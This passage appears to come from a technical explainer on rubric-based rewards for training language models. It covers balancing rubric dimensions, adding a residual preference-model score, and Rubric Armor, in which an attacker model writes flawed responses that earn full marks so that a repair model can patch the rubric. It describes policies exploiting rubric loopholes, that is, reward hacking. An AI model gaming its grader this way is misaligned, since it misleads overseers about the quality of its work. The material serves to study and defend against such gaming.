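Suppose content carries 80 percent of the weight and style 20 percent, and one attempt scores 0.2 above average on content and 0.5 below average on style. Its weighted sum is 0.06 above average, so training makes it more likely. Now suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 for content and 0.25 for style. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives +1 and −2. Their unweighted average is −0.5, so training on that average makes the same attempt less likely.

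The table compares this method with rubric dropout for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, again averaged over updates 400 to 600.

| Test | Untrained | Weighted sum | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
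| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

The GPQA Diamond result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on a judge, although the test has only 198 questions. In medicine, where the weights were already more even, balancing did no better than dropout.

Giving every dimension equal influence isn't always right, because style would then count as much as factual reliability. Within a dimension, easy criteria can still outweigh an essential one. Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise, much as dividing by a small gain did in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*.

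#### Recovering what the rubric leaves out

Balancing can't help with qualities that no criterion mentions, and each chat rubric covered only some of the five dimensions. Xia and colleagues therefore add the score of an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences. Much of that score repeats what the rubric already measures, so they first predict it from the rubric's dimensions with a linear regression and keep only the remainder:

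extra dimension = (preference score − predicted score) / standard deviation of the difference.

If a response has a preference score of 1.2 and the rubric predicts 0.9, only the difference of 0.3 counts, after rescaling. Xia and colleagues report that this worked better in chat than training on either score alone or on their sum.

The remainder is the part of the reward model's score that the rubric doesn't predict. It could reflect tact or good judgement about what to leave out, but it could also reflect a bias toward long answers or neat formatting, and the regression can't separate these.

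### Searching for loopholes before training

Another approach is to look for gaps before the policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to attack and repair a rubric in rounds:

1. An attacker writes a response that should get full marks despite a serious defect.
2. The usual judge scores it. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
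3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the response loses points.
4. The usual judge confirms the lower score, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the repaired rubric also checks the location.

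On nine sets of response pairs with a known winner, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy was 72.8 percent when the sample responses were written without trying to exploit the rubric, so the deliberate attacks produced much of the gain. Accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to training, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues also report that the repaired rubrics gave the best results after reinforcement learning in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies.

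However, the repair only has to bring the bad response below full marks, and the rubrics weight every criterion equally. If a rubric of ten criteria gains one to catch a serious error, a response with that error can still score 10/11, or 0.91. The search adds missing criteria but still lets a response offset a serious error by meeting the other criteria, so a rubric repaired this way would still need a gate or grouping for its most important criteria.
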